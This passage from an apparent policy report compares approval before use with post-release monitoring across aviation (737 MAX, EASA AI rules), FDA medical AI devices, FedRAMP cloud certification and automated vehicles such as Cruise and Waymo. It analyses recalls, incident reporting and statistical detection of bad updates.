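The FAA's estimate depended heavily on how well pilots would cope. According to the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, the FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would follow the directive and react successfully within ten seconds. But one of the two known activations in October had already ended in a crash. At that success rate, the chance of at least one crash in two activations was only about 2%. The FAA had some reason to expect better results, because the October crews had not seen the new instructions. After the Ethiopian crash, however, two of the three known activations had killed everyone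 aboard, whereas Bishop's example assumes one accident per 1,000 dangerous failures.

Even then, the FAA did not ground the aircraft immediately. China grounded it on 11 March and EASA on 12 March, the day the FAA said its review gave no basis for a grounding order. The FAA issued one on 13 March, when new evidence suggested that the two accidents were similar. To get the MAX approved, Boeing had to show the FAA that it was safe, but once the aircraft was in service, the FAA wanted evidence of danger before it would stop the flights. A regulator that relies on monitoring therefore needs to decide in advance what evidence would be enough to stop a system's use, and who has to produce it.

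The two crashes were 132 days apart. The grounding lasted 20 months, until the FAA approved a version of MCAS that compares two sensors, activates only once per event and cannot overpower the pilots. Investigators had identified the role of MCAS within weeks of the first crash, so diagnosis was not the main difficulty. Grounding the aircraft after the first crash would have prevented the second, but the interruption would have been much longer than the three-month repairs in Bishop's example.

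After the crashes, the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the certificates that confirm each finished MAX is safe to operate. It returned that power for all MAX aircraft in July 2026, after a trial in which the FAA and Boeing issued certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, 2026). Over eight months, the FAA found that production quality was comparable whichever of them issued the certificates. The regulator relaxed its own checks based on monitoring, but only its checks on how Boeing builds an approved design.

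### Plans for machine learning

EASA does not propose replacing approval with monitoring for machine learning. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". It suggests that authorities ask applicants to describe the system's purpose, limits, data, validation evidence and monitoring plan before discussing detailed routes to approval.

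EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They set general standards for AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that acts under human oversight (Level 2). On its page for the proposal, EASA expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

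In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be. It also bars safety-related systems from learning while in operation. Developers would retrain them offline and introduce each new version through a controlled and documented change. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators and watch for deviations in service.

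The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position in the same article. It considers AI systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or trace how they make decisions, and it wants regulators to hold AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system. That would exclude many neural networks, however well they performed in tests or in service.

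In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft technical guidance that also covers Level 3, in which AI may operate with little or no human intervention, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Comments closed on 12 August. An early product, an AI system for detecting other aircraft, may show how EASA intends to combine approval with monitoring. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, the manager of EASA's AI programme said the system might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service.

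The FAA is proceeding case by case. In its principles for AI safety assurance, it recommends an incremental approach and distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* describes the incremental approach as building from concrete examples instead of trying to regulate every possibility in advance. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on 28 September 2026, although the FAA publishes its advisory circulars elsewhere.

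The FAA also wants to use industry standards. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ED-324 or ARP6983. In August 2025 they were aiming to publish it in June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG 114* page gave a target of 31 December 2026. Under EASA's plan, a developer can use in-service data to find a problem with a learned component, but the retrained version still has to go through a controlled change before it flies.

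## Monitoring in place of re-approval: medical software and cloud services

Outside aviation, American regulators of medical software and cloud services allow some changes without a new approval, as long as the original product passed a review and someone keeps checking it.

### Clearance by similarity

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices, including software that helps diagnose or treat patients, into three classes by risk. The maker of a Class III device, such as a pacemaker, usually has to show with clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Most AI devices are in Class II. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* counts more than 878 AI devices that the FDA authorized between 1997 and March 2024.

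The maker of a Class II device usually needs only a clearance called a 510(k). To get it, the maker must show that the device has the same intended use as a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. If the technology differs, the new device must be at least as safe and effective as the predicate and must not raise different questions of safety. A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate can go through De Novo classification, and later devices can then use it as their predicate.

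Nearly all AI-enabled devices have come through the 510(k) route, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. This route does not require prospective testing on people, and many devices enter the market with little or no clinical evaluation. The first demonstration that a device is safe can therefore be much weaker than the one for an airliner.

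A clearance covers the version that the FDA reviewed. The developer needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a neural network can alter its answer to any input, so a developer that wants to retrain four times a year might face four reviews.

### The Pre-Cert pilot

The FDA first tried to reduce this burden by examining developers more closely and their products less. It began the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot in July 2017. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes four steps. The FDA would appraise how well a company designed, tested and maintained software. It would then decide whether a particular product needed a review before release. If it did, the review would be shorter than usual. After release, the company would use data on real-world performance to check that the product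 was still safe and effective. If a product skipped the review, the appraisal of the company and the monitoring after release would have completely replaced showing beforehand that the product itself was safe.

*The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, the FDA's final report of September 2022, describes two tests of the idea. In the first, FDA staff went back to products they had already reviewed and replaced some of the usual software documents with the results of a company appraisal. They could work with either a brief statement that the company was precertified or a full report, but a high-level summary was the least useful because it raised more questions than it answered. In the second, new products went through an ordinary De Novo review, and the FDA compared the result with a mock Pre-Cert package that did not affect the decision.

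The second test covered few devices. The pilot had only nine companies, because an agency that collects the same information from ten or more companies needs permission from the White House budget office. The pilot also had to use the De Novo route, which most new products do not need. Any special conditions the FDA set for a participant's product would have applied to every later device that used that product as a predicate, including devices from companies outside the pilot. The FDA also could not require participants to hand over extra data. They volunteered a lot, but in forms that were hard to compare.

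The appraisals did produce some useful results. FDA staff collected 250 possible measures of a company's performance, in nine categories that included complaints, defects and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version). They learned more from such measures than from reading a company's procedures. But the FDA had chosen not to set its criteria before the first appraisals, and the results were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions.

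The FDA ended the pilot because it judged the approach impractical under existing law. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* quotes an expert who had warned early on that the agency lacked the authority and felt vindicated. Changing the law might not have been enough, because the FDA also found that company appraisals could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Nor could it yet identify low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would suffice.

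That finding is unsurprising, because a company with excellent engineers can still train an AI on scans from hospitals unlike the ones that will use it. A run of good products would not guarantee that the next one is good either, as Littlewood and Strigini showed for development methods. The pilot provides much less evidence about monitoring, because no product reached patients on the basis of an appraisal, so nobody learned whether real-world data would have exposed a bad one.

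### Agreeing on changes in advance

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA a narrower power, which lets it review a developer's predetermined change control plan together with the device. FDA guidance asks the developer to describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will collect data and retrain, test and release each new version, and assess the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. The EU AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider decides on in advance.

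Suppose an AI looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head and moves suspicious scans to the front of the radiologist's queue. A radiologist still reads every scan. The cleared version flags 95% of the scans that show a bleed. The developer expects hospitals to buy new scanners, so its plan allows it to retrain the same network on images from those scanners.

The plan requires a test on 1,000 scans with bleeds that the developer has not used before. The results must let the developer be 95% confident that the new version flags more than 93% of bleeds. If it flags 950 of the 1,000, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is above 93.7%, so the version meets this requirement. If the developer had only 100 such scans and the AI flagged 95, the developer could be 95% confident only that the true rate is above about 90%, and the version would fail. The plan also limits false alarms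 and sets a separate minimum for the old scanners, since retraining could improve results on the new scanners but worsen them on the old ones.

| Proposed change | Can the developer release it without a new review? |
|---|---|
| Retrain on images from the new scanners | Yes, if the new version passes every test in the plan |
| Reduce false alarms by letting the AI flag only 92% of bleeds | No, because it would fail the test |
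| Also flag blocked arteries | No, because this is a new intended use |
| Use the AI on children when the clearance covers only adults | No, because the plan covers only adults |
| Let the AI retrain itself after every scan | No, because nobody would test each version first |
| Repair a security flaw without affecting the AI's results | Usually yes, even without a plan |

A badly written plan could let quality slip a little at a time. If each version only had to come within two percentage points of the one before, five updates could take the AI from 95% to 85%. A fixed minimum prevents this. The law also addresses the problem across products, because another company that uses the AI as a predicate must use the version from before any planned changes.

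The developer can also pass the test by chance after enough attempts. A version that flags exactly 93% of bleeds has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the developer tests ten such versions, each on a fresh set of scans, the chance that at least one passes is up to about 40%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require the developer to record the failures.

Under such a plan, the FDA accepts the test in advance but does not see the result before the new version reaches patients. The developer's own testing replaces most of what a second approval would have involved. Field monitoring has to catch whatever the test misses, such as errors caused by a hospital's unusual scanner setup.

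### How quickly monitoring could find a bad update

Suppose ten hospitals use the AI, and each scans 20 heads a day, one of which shows a bleed. An update passes its test but flags only 85% of bleeds in these hospitals instead of 95%. Each week, the developer compares the AI's flags with the radiologists' reports and investigates if the AI missed eight or more bleeds.

The hospitals see 70 bleeds a week. The old version would usually miss three or four of them, and would miss eight or more by chance in only about one week in 40. The bad update would miss ten or eleven on average, and eight or more in about five weeks out of six. The developer would therefore probably notice the problem within a week, after the software had failed to flag about seven more bleeds than usual. Those patients would wait longer, but a radiologist would still read their scans.

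This works because the radiologist's report shows the right answer. Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *RAISE*, propose having experts check a share of the AI's results, along with automatic checks that the images are of the right kind and quality. They also want each hospital to test an AI on its own patients before using it, because diseases vary from place to place. They treat monitoring as an addition to strong testing before use. Many products lack built-in safety checks. Nearly 700 AI devices were on the market at the time, and they thought building monitoring separately for each one would be too expensive, so they suggest building it into the platform a hospital uses to run all its AI.

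If nobody compares the AI with the radiologists, the usual computer alarms are little help. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, point out that a model can get worse while its processor and memory use look normal. They reviewed 44 studies of tools for monitoring and auditing AI in use. Many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic conditions or over a long period. The tools also rarely linked a warning to someone responsible for acting on it.

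### What recalls and incident reports reveal

In practice, the FDA relies heavily on recalls and incident reports. A medical device recall is often a correction, such as a software update, and the maker usually starts it voluntarily.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%) had been recalled, with a median time from authorization to recall of 1.2 years. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps* matched the FDA's list of AI devices with the agency's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement.

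The monitoring system finds faults, some of them quickly, but half of the recalled devices in the first study had been authorized for more than 14 months before the recall. The true delays are probably longer, because the calculation leaves out devices that will be recalled later. A low recall rate can mean either that devices work well or that nobody has noticed them failing. Finding out which would require separately checking a sample of devices that have never been recalled.

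Evidence from before release seems to matter too. Makers had reported a clinical performance study for only 13 of the 43 recalled devices, and only four of those reports described the study's design. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that missing information about such studies was among the factors most strongly associated with recall risk. This is a reason to doubt that monitoring will make up for weak evidence of safety before release. It does not prove that clinical studies prevent recalls, since companies that run them may also be more careful in other ways. The paper also found that few AI devices had formally left the market.

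Incident reports depend on somebody suspecting the device. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that their devices may have caused. *More than Algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 reports the FDA received about machine-learning devices between 2015 and October 2021. About 16% described actual harm. Problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images, contributed to 82% of the events. Mistakes in using the device accounted for 7%, but were about four times as likely to cause harm.

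These percentages cover only reported failures, which may differ from the failures that happened. Staff can easily see that an image is blurred, but in the CT example, a doctor whose patient waited an extra hour may never learn that the AI should have flagged the scan. The bad update could cause seven extra missed flags a week without anyone filing an incident report.

The FDA has acknowledged that it needs better methods. In September 2025, it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which data to collect, what should trigger a closer look, and how to respond when performance falls. It wanted methods already in use at scale. The request created no new duties.

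Later that December, the FDA announced a pilot called TEMPO for digital devices that help manage chronic conditions. Under the pilot, the FDA can choose not to enforce premarket requirements for selected products while their makers collect and report real-world data. The agency began taking expressions of interest in January 2026. TEMPO goes much further than a change control plan because monitoring could begin before the FDA has authorized any version of the product. It therefore needs the outcome data that the recall and incident systems often don't provide.

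### Authorizing a cloud service

In the US government, a senior official must accept the risk of running a computer system before an agency puts it into use. The official bases this decision on an assessment of the system's controls, which are safeguards such as encryption, two-step login and the prompt removal of former employees' accounts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the catalogue of controls. Agencies traditionally repeated the assessment and the decision about every three years, or after a major change.

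NIST's guidance also allows "ongoing authorization", in which the official reconsiders the risk on an agreed schedule, and after certain events, using up-to-date monitoring data. To qualify, the system must already have its first authorization and be in operation, and the agency must have a programme that monitors all of its controls closely and often enough. The official still has to decide whether to accept the risk, but staff no longer have to assemble a complete new case each time.

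Frequent checks have a clear advantage for this kind of evidence. Suppose somebody accidentally switches off two-step login for an administrator. Assessors who check once a year would take six months on average to find the mistake, while an automated daily check would take about 12 hours.

When an agency uses a commercial cloud service, much of the evidence comes from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which reviews a service once so that many agencies can reuse the results. According to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026), under the older process, known as Rev5, the provider assembled a file of hundreds or thousands of pages, hired an outside assessor, and found an agency willing to grant the first authorization.

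FedRAMP has been replacing that process with one called 20x. Providers can apply without a sponsoring agency and show how their practices meet a set of "key security indicators". After the first pilot, with about ten providers, FedRAMP's security director said that providers could move from annual assessments to reporting their security in near real time. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* reports that, under the new rules, a provider should update its file automatically as changes occur.

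FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that 20x was no longer a pilot. FedRAMP opened applications for the entry-level Class A on 3 August and for Classes B and C, which roughly match the old low and moderate levels, on 31 August. In November, FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* counted seven Class A certifications and reported that the AI company Perplexity had received the first full certification in Class C. OpenAI's ChatGPT was among the services with a Class C certification from the pilot, and nearly 100 products had begun the process. No service yet had a 20x certification in Class D, which is for the most sensitive data. FedRAMP (2026) published proposed requirements for a Class D pilot on 15 October.

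According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, FedRAMP will accept no new certifications under its old process, Rev5, after 11 June 2027, and existing ones will remain active until at least the end of 2028. FedRAMP has also replaced the term "authorization" with "certification", because many people wrongly believed that it accepted the risk on behalf of the whole government, a decision each agency still has to make. "Continuous monitoring" has become "ongoing certification", because most people had come to use the old term to mean vulnerability scans. Providers that fail to keep up the broader checks will lose their certification.

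### What control monitoring misses

Even the broader checks concern safeguards. They can help show that Perplexity protects the Department of Agriculture's data, but they don't test whether its answers to the department's staff are correct. They may not reveal a theft of data either.

In May 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and read the mail of more than 500 people in 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the hackers had obtained a digital key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, which prove that a user has permission to enter. The key let them make tokens that the email service accepted as genuine. An automatic check that the service required signed tokens would have passed throughout the attack.

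Microsoft did not detect the theft of the key. The State Department noticed unusual access to its mailboxes on 15 June, and the next day a rule that its staff had written raised several alerts. The rule used a log of which messages users had opened, available only to customers who paid for a premium service. The rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated the new alerts and told Microsoft. Microsoft took another ten days to discover that somebody was forging tokens. By then, the hackers had been inside some mailboxes for at least six weeks and had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

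Better control monitoring could still have helped. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it by March 2021, but postponed this because of technical difficulties. A strict check on the age of keys would have flagged this one for two years before the attack. The Board also found that other cloud providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. But the State Department discovered the attack by watching what was happening to its mail, which is closer to monitoring harm. A single case cannot show how often control monitoring misses a breach, and the attacks that safeguards prevent are hard to count.

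The case also shows why a long record of passed security checks is weaker evidence about the next attack than a long record of correctly read scans is about the next patient. Attackers look for whatever the checks leave out, whereas a hospital's new CT scanner isn't designed to produce images that the AI will misread. The Board recommended that the government be able to order special reviews of authorized services after especially serious incidents, instead of relying only on routine monitoring.

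### What makes the substitution easier

The CT developer can detect a bad update within a week partly because it knows how the cleared version performed. Eight missed bleeds are a warning only because the old version usually missed three or four. A developer releasing a first version has no such record and would have to judge from other evidence whether eight misses were normal. A baseline also reveals changes only in what it measures. FedRAMP's first review establishes which safeguards a service has, so later checks can show that a safeguard has disappeared, but not that the service has become less accurate.

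Limits on what a developer can change keep the baseline relevant. If the developer retrains the same network for the same patients, the old and new results are comparable. If the developer also has the network detect blocked arteries, its record on bleeds doesn't show how well it will do the new task. Cloud services change more freely, so it is harder to say in advance what a later version may do. Their ongoing authorization therefore depends more on an official who keeps reconsidering the risk.

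Developers often try to limit the harm from an update by releasing it to a few users first. In the CT example, this does little to reduce the harm before the alarm. The developer needs about 70 bleeds to spot the problem, which would take one week in ten hospitals or ten weeks in one, and the bad update would cause about seven extra missed flags either way. A smaller release helps after the alarm if hospitals keep using the AI while the developer repairs it. If the repair takes three months, ten hospitals would have about 90 more missed flags and one hospital about nine. If the developer can restore the old version within an hour, there would be almost none in either case. A rollback is especially valuable here because the FDA has already cleared the old version.

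A rollback cannot undo harm already done, so it is less useful where most of the harm happens at once. Microsoft could stop accepting the stolen key, but it could not retrieve 60,000 emails. A hospital may also find it hard to restore an old version if other software depends on the new one.

Withdrawing the whole product can be harder still. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. From 2020, reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the service encrypted data as it moved between servers, but for years did not get the detail they wanted. Microsoft replied that FedRAMP had no standard for such diagrams and that it had supplied comprehensive documentation. In late 2024, an internal report still expressed a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

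FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, with a warning to agencies, largely because agencies across the government were already using it. The rules had let them adopt it during the review, and by the end the reviewers felt they had little choice. A regulator that plans to rely on withdrawal has to limit how widely a product is used before the review is finished.

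## Automated vehicles: recall after harm or approval before use

U.S. federal car regulators normally deal with products already in use, because a company can put a driverless car on public roads before any federal official has accepted evidence that it drives safely.

Under a 1966 law, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes these standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but not how well an automated system drives. If NHTSA finds a safety defect in vehicles already in use, it can order a recall, which for software usually means an update sent over a mobile network. Companies test their cars before release, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, writes a safety case, but no federal official has to accept it.

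Other authorities require more before use begins.

| | What an authority must accept before use | What it relies on afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Nothing about how the car drives | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
| California | A permit application for each stage, from testing to paid rides | Crash reports and the power to suspend permits |
| UN regulation, in countries that approve vehicles | An audited safety management system and evidence of no unreasonable risk | Reports on performance in service and data recorded by the vehicle |
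| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Evidence that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Government monitoring, investigations, fines and withdrawal of authorisation |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and commercial use. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides which companies may carry paying passengers. Companies therefore expand in stages, as in confidence bootstrapping. However, California does not calculate how much future driving each stage's record supports.

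The British Act bases its standard on careful and competent human drivers, which excludes drunk and distracted ones. A named company must take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives, and it commits a crime if it withholds safety information from the regulator. As of June 2025, the government planned to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

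### New rules in 2026

A UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must use simulation, track tests and road trials to show that its system drives at least as well as a competent human. It must then keep monitoring the system and reporting its performance. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as central to the regulation.

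The rules have two legal forms, one for countries that approve vehicles before sale and one that also suits countries with self-certification, such as the United States. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, explains that the second form takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, so the June vote did not change what Waymo has to show in the United States. WAM expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave the date as January 2027.

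The BUILD America 250 Act, a bill in Congress, would require safety cases for driverless trucks. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) reports, despite its headline, that only a House committee had approved the bill, by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write the standard, so even if the bill passed quickly, a working requirement would probably not be in place before 2028. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* notes that makers would still certify their own trucks. Each safety case would have to show that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver and that it can recognise a school bus.

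A separate bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would cover cars as well as trucks. FreightWaves' *Congress Wants to Put Driverless 80,000-Pound Trucks on the Road* (2026) reports that the main association of small trucking businesses opposes it because driverless trucks could use public roads without independent safety checks. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was also working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

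### What crash reports leave out

Until such rules exist, federal monitoring depends heavily on NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021. Companies must report a crash if an automated system was in use at any point within 30 seconds of the impact. Since June 2025 they have had five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies, a pedestrian is hit or an airbag deploys. They report other crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

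The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, had to clean these reports extensively before using them. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers took the reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed hundreds of duplicates, along with incidents that were not really crashes or happened off public roads. That left 736 crashes with the automation engaged. The researchers judged that a human driver would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. Many of the others were trivial, because until 2025 a car that scraped its underside while entering a car park counted as a crash.

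Companies do not have to report how far their cars drive. If two companies each report ten crashes, one may have driven a million miles and the other ten million. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026) reports that a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would require commercial services to report their mileage quarterly.

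The order also leaves out dangerous events that don't end in a crash. NHTSA gets a report if a car runs a red light and kills a cyclist, but not if it makes the same mistake and hits nobody. The order usually misses harm from delay too. The Verge Today (2026) describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, in March 2026, and notes that such incidents rarely appear in the required reports.

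### Cruise's missing facts

The reporting system also depends on companies describing incidents in full. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began pulling the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

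Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they began meeting officials. Lawyers hired to investigate the company's response later found that staff had tried to play the full video in several meetings, but that connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging, and the company's first written report to NHTSA, filed that day, also left it out.

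The DMV said it had seen footage only up to the first stop and had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the DMV the whole video. The DMV received a full copy on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the collision. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash.

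The fines came later and were small. Cruise paid $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA, and in November 2024 it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The following month General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. Losing the permits, which only California could take away, probably damaged the company far more than the fines did.

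The Cruise case is evidence against relying on company reports, but the truth came out within weeks, partly because the car had recorded the whole incident. A regulator with automatic access to recordings of serious crashes would not have needed Cruise to describe this one. The UN rules require vehicles to store such data for oversight.

More test driving would probably not have exposed the fault. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver. But an assessor reviewing a safety case could have asked what the car does after it hits a person, and objected before the first ride if the answer was that it might pull over without checking whether someone was underneath.

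### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars began to break this rule after a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted the behaviour of other road users. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, attributes the problem to the effect of the new predictions on an existing feature meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on.

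Waymo's field monitoring found the first known case, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus on 22 September. NHTSA learned of the problem from the press, which had footage of a Waymo driving around a school bus in Atlanta that same day. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the file that opened its investigation on 17 October, lists one incident reported by the media and none reported by the manufacturer. No car had hit anything, so the order did not require a report. Waymo did file a report three months later, when one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

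Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such incidents. The company sent an urgent update between 5 and 17 November. The repair reached every car eight weeks after the first known case, compared with three months in Bishop's aviation example.

The Austin school district was not satisfied, and it had evidence that did not depend on Waymo, because its buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter of 20 November, listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Some of the cars in those five cases may not have received the update yet, because installation took until 17 November. In one case, a car passed a bus while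 a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours school buses were running. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district said Waymo refused. Waymo filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, after it had updated them all.

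Waymo has accepted temporary limits for other faults. In 2026 it restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars might enter closed construction zones, and NHTSA recorded the restriction while a permanent repair was still in development. Waymo also tightened its weather limits because its cars might drive into floodwater. It would have lost much of its morning and evening taxi demand by avoiding Austin's streets during bus hours, but this restriction would also have kept people safe while engineers worked on a repair.

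Violations continued after the update. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas* put Austin's total at two dozen or more by late January 2026. That implies at least five more in about six weeks of school, a little over half the earlier rate. The update may well have helped, but the figures are too rough to confirm it.

At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.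 Five other vehicles passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

In Bishop's model, failures stop once engineers remove the fault that causes them. Here, a flaw in the software's reasoning and a remote assistant's wrong answer produced the same failure. Updating the software could not prevent assistants from giving wrong answers, but they are also part of the system that Waymo has to make safe.

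In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

Both statements can be true. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and about 35 weeks of school then passed before the new investigation. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period, and violations per week fell by half after the update, about two-thirds of them would still have come after it. NHTSA's finding therefore shows that the update did not end the violations, but it does not show that the update failed to reduce them. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most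 Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

Waymo says its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers, and that Austin used to record more than 10,000 violations by human drivers a year. That is a fair point about overall risk, but Austin has vastly more human drivers than Waymos, and comparing the two groups would require knowing how many stopped buses each met.

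### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo's crash record is much better than its record with school buses might suggest. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same places. It counts every crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault.

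Waymo's published reductions imply the counts in this table. The 95% intervals are approximate and treat the human benchmark as exact.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

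These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Waymo builds the benchmark from local police records and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the estimated 32% that people never report. It doesn't make this adjustment for serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

Other choices might favour Waymo. A crash counts as serious only if Waymo can obtain a police report that says so, and cases without a report stay in an "unknown" category. Only three crashes were counted as serious, so three more among the unknown cases would double the total, although the reduction would still be about 90%. The benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Comparing Waymo with everyone on the road shows its effect on present safety, but is weaker evidence of whether it meets Britain's standard of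 a careful and competent driver.

The IIHS study supports the main result with a more cautious method. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Smart Cities Dive reports rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had not driven far. Since people fail to report about half of crashes, the real advantage may be larger.

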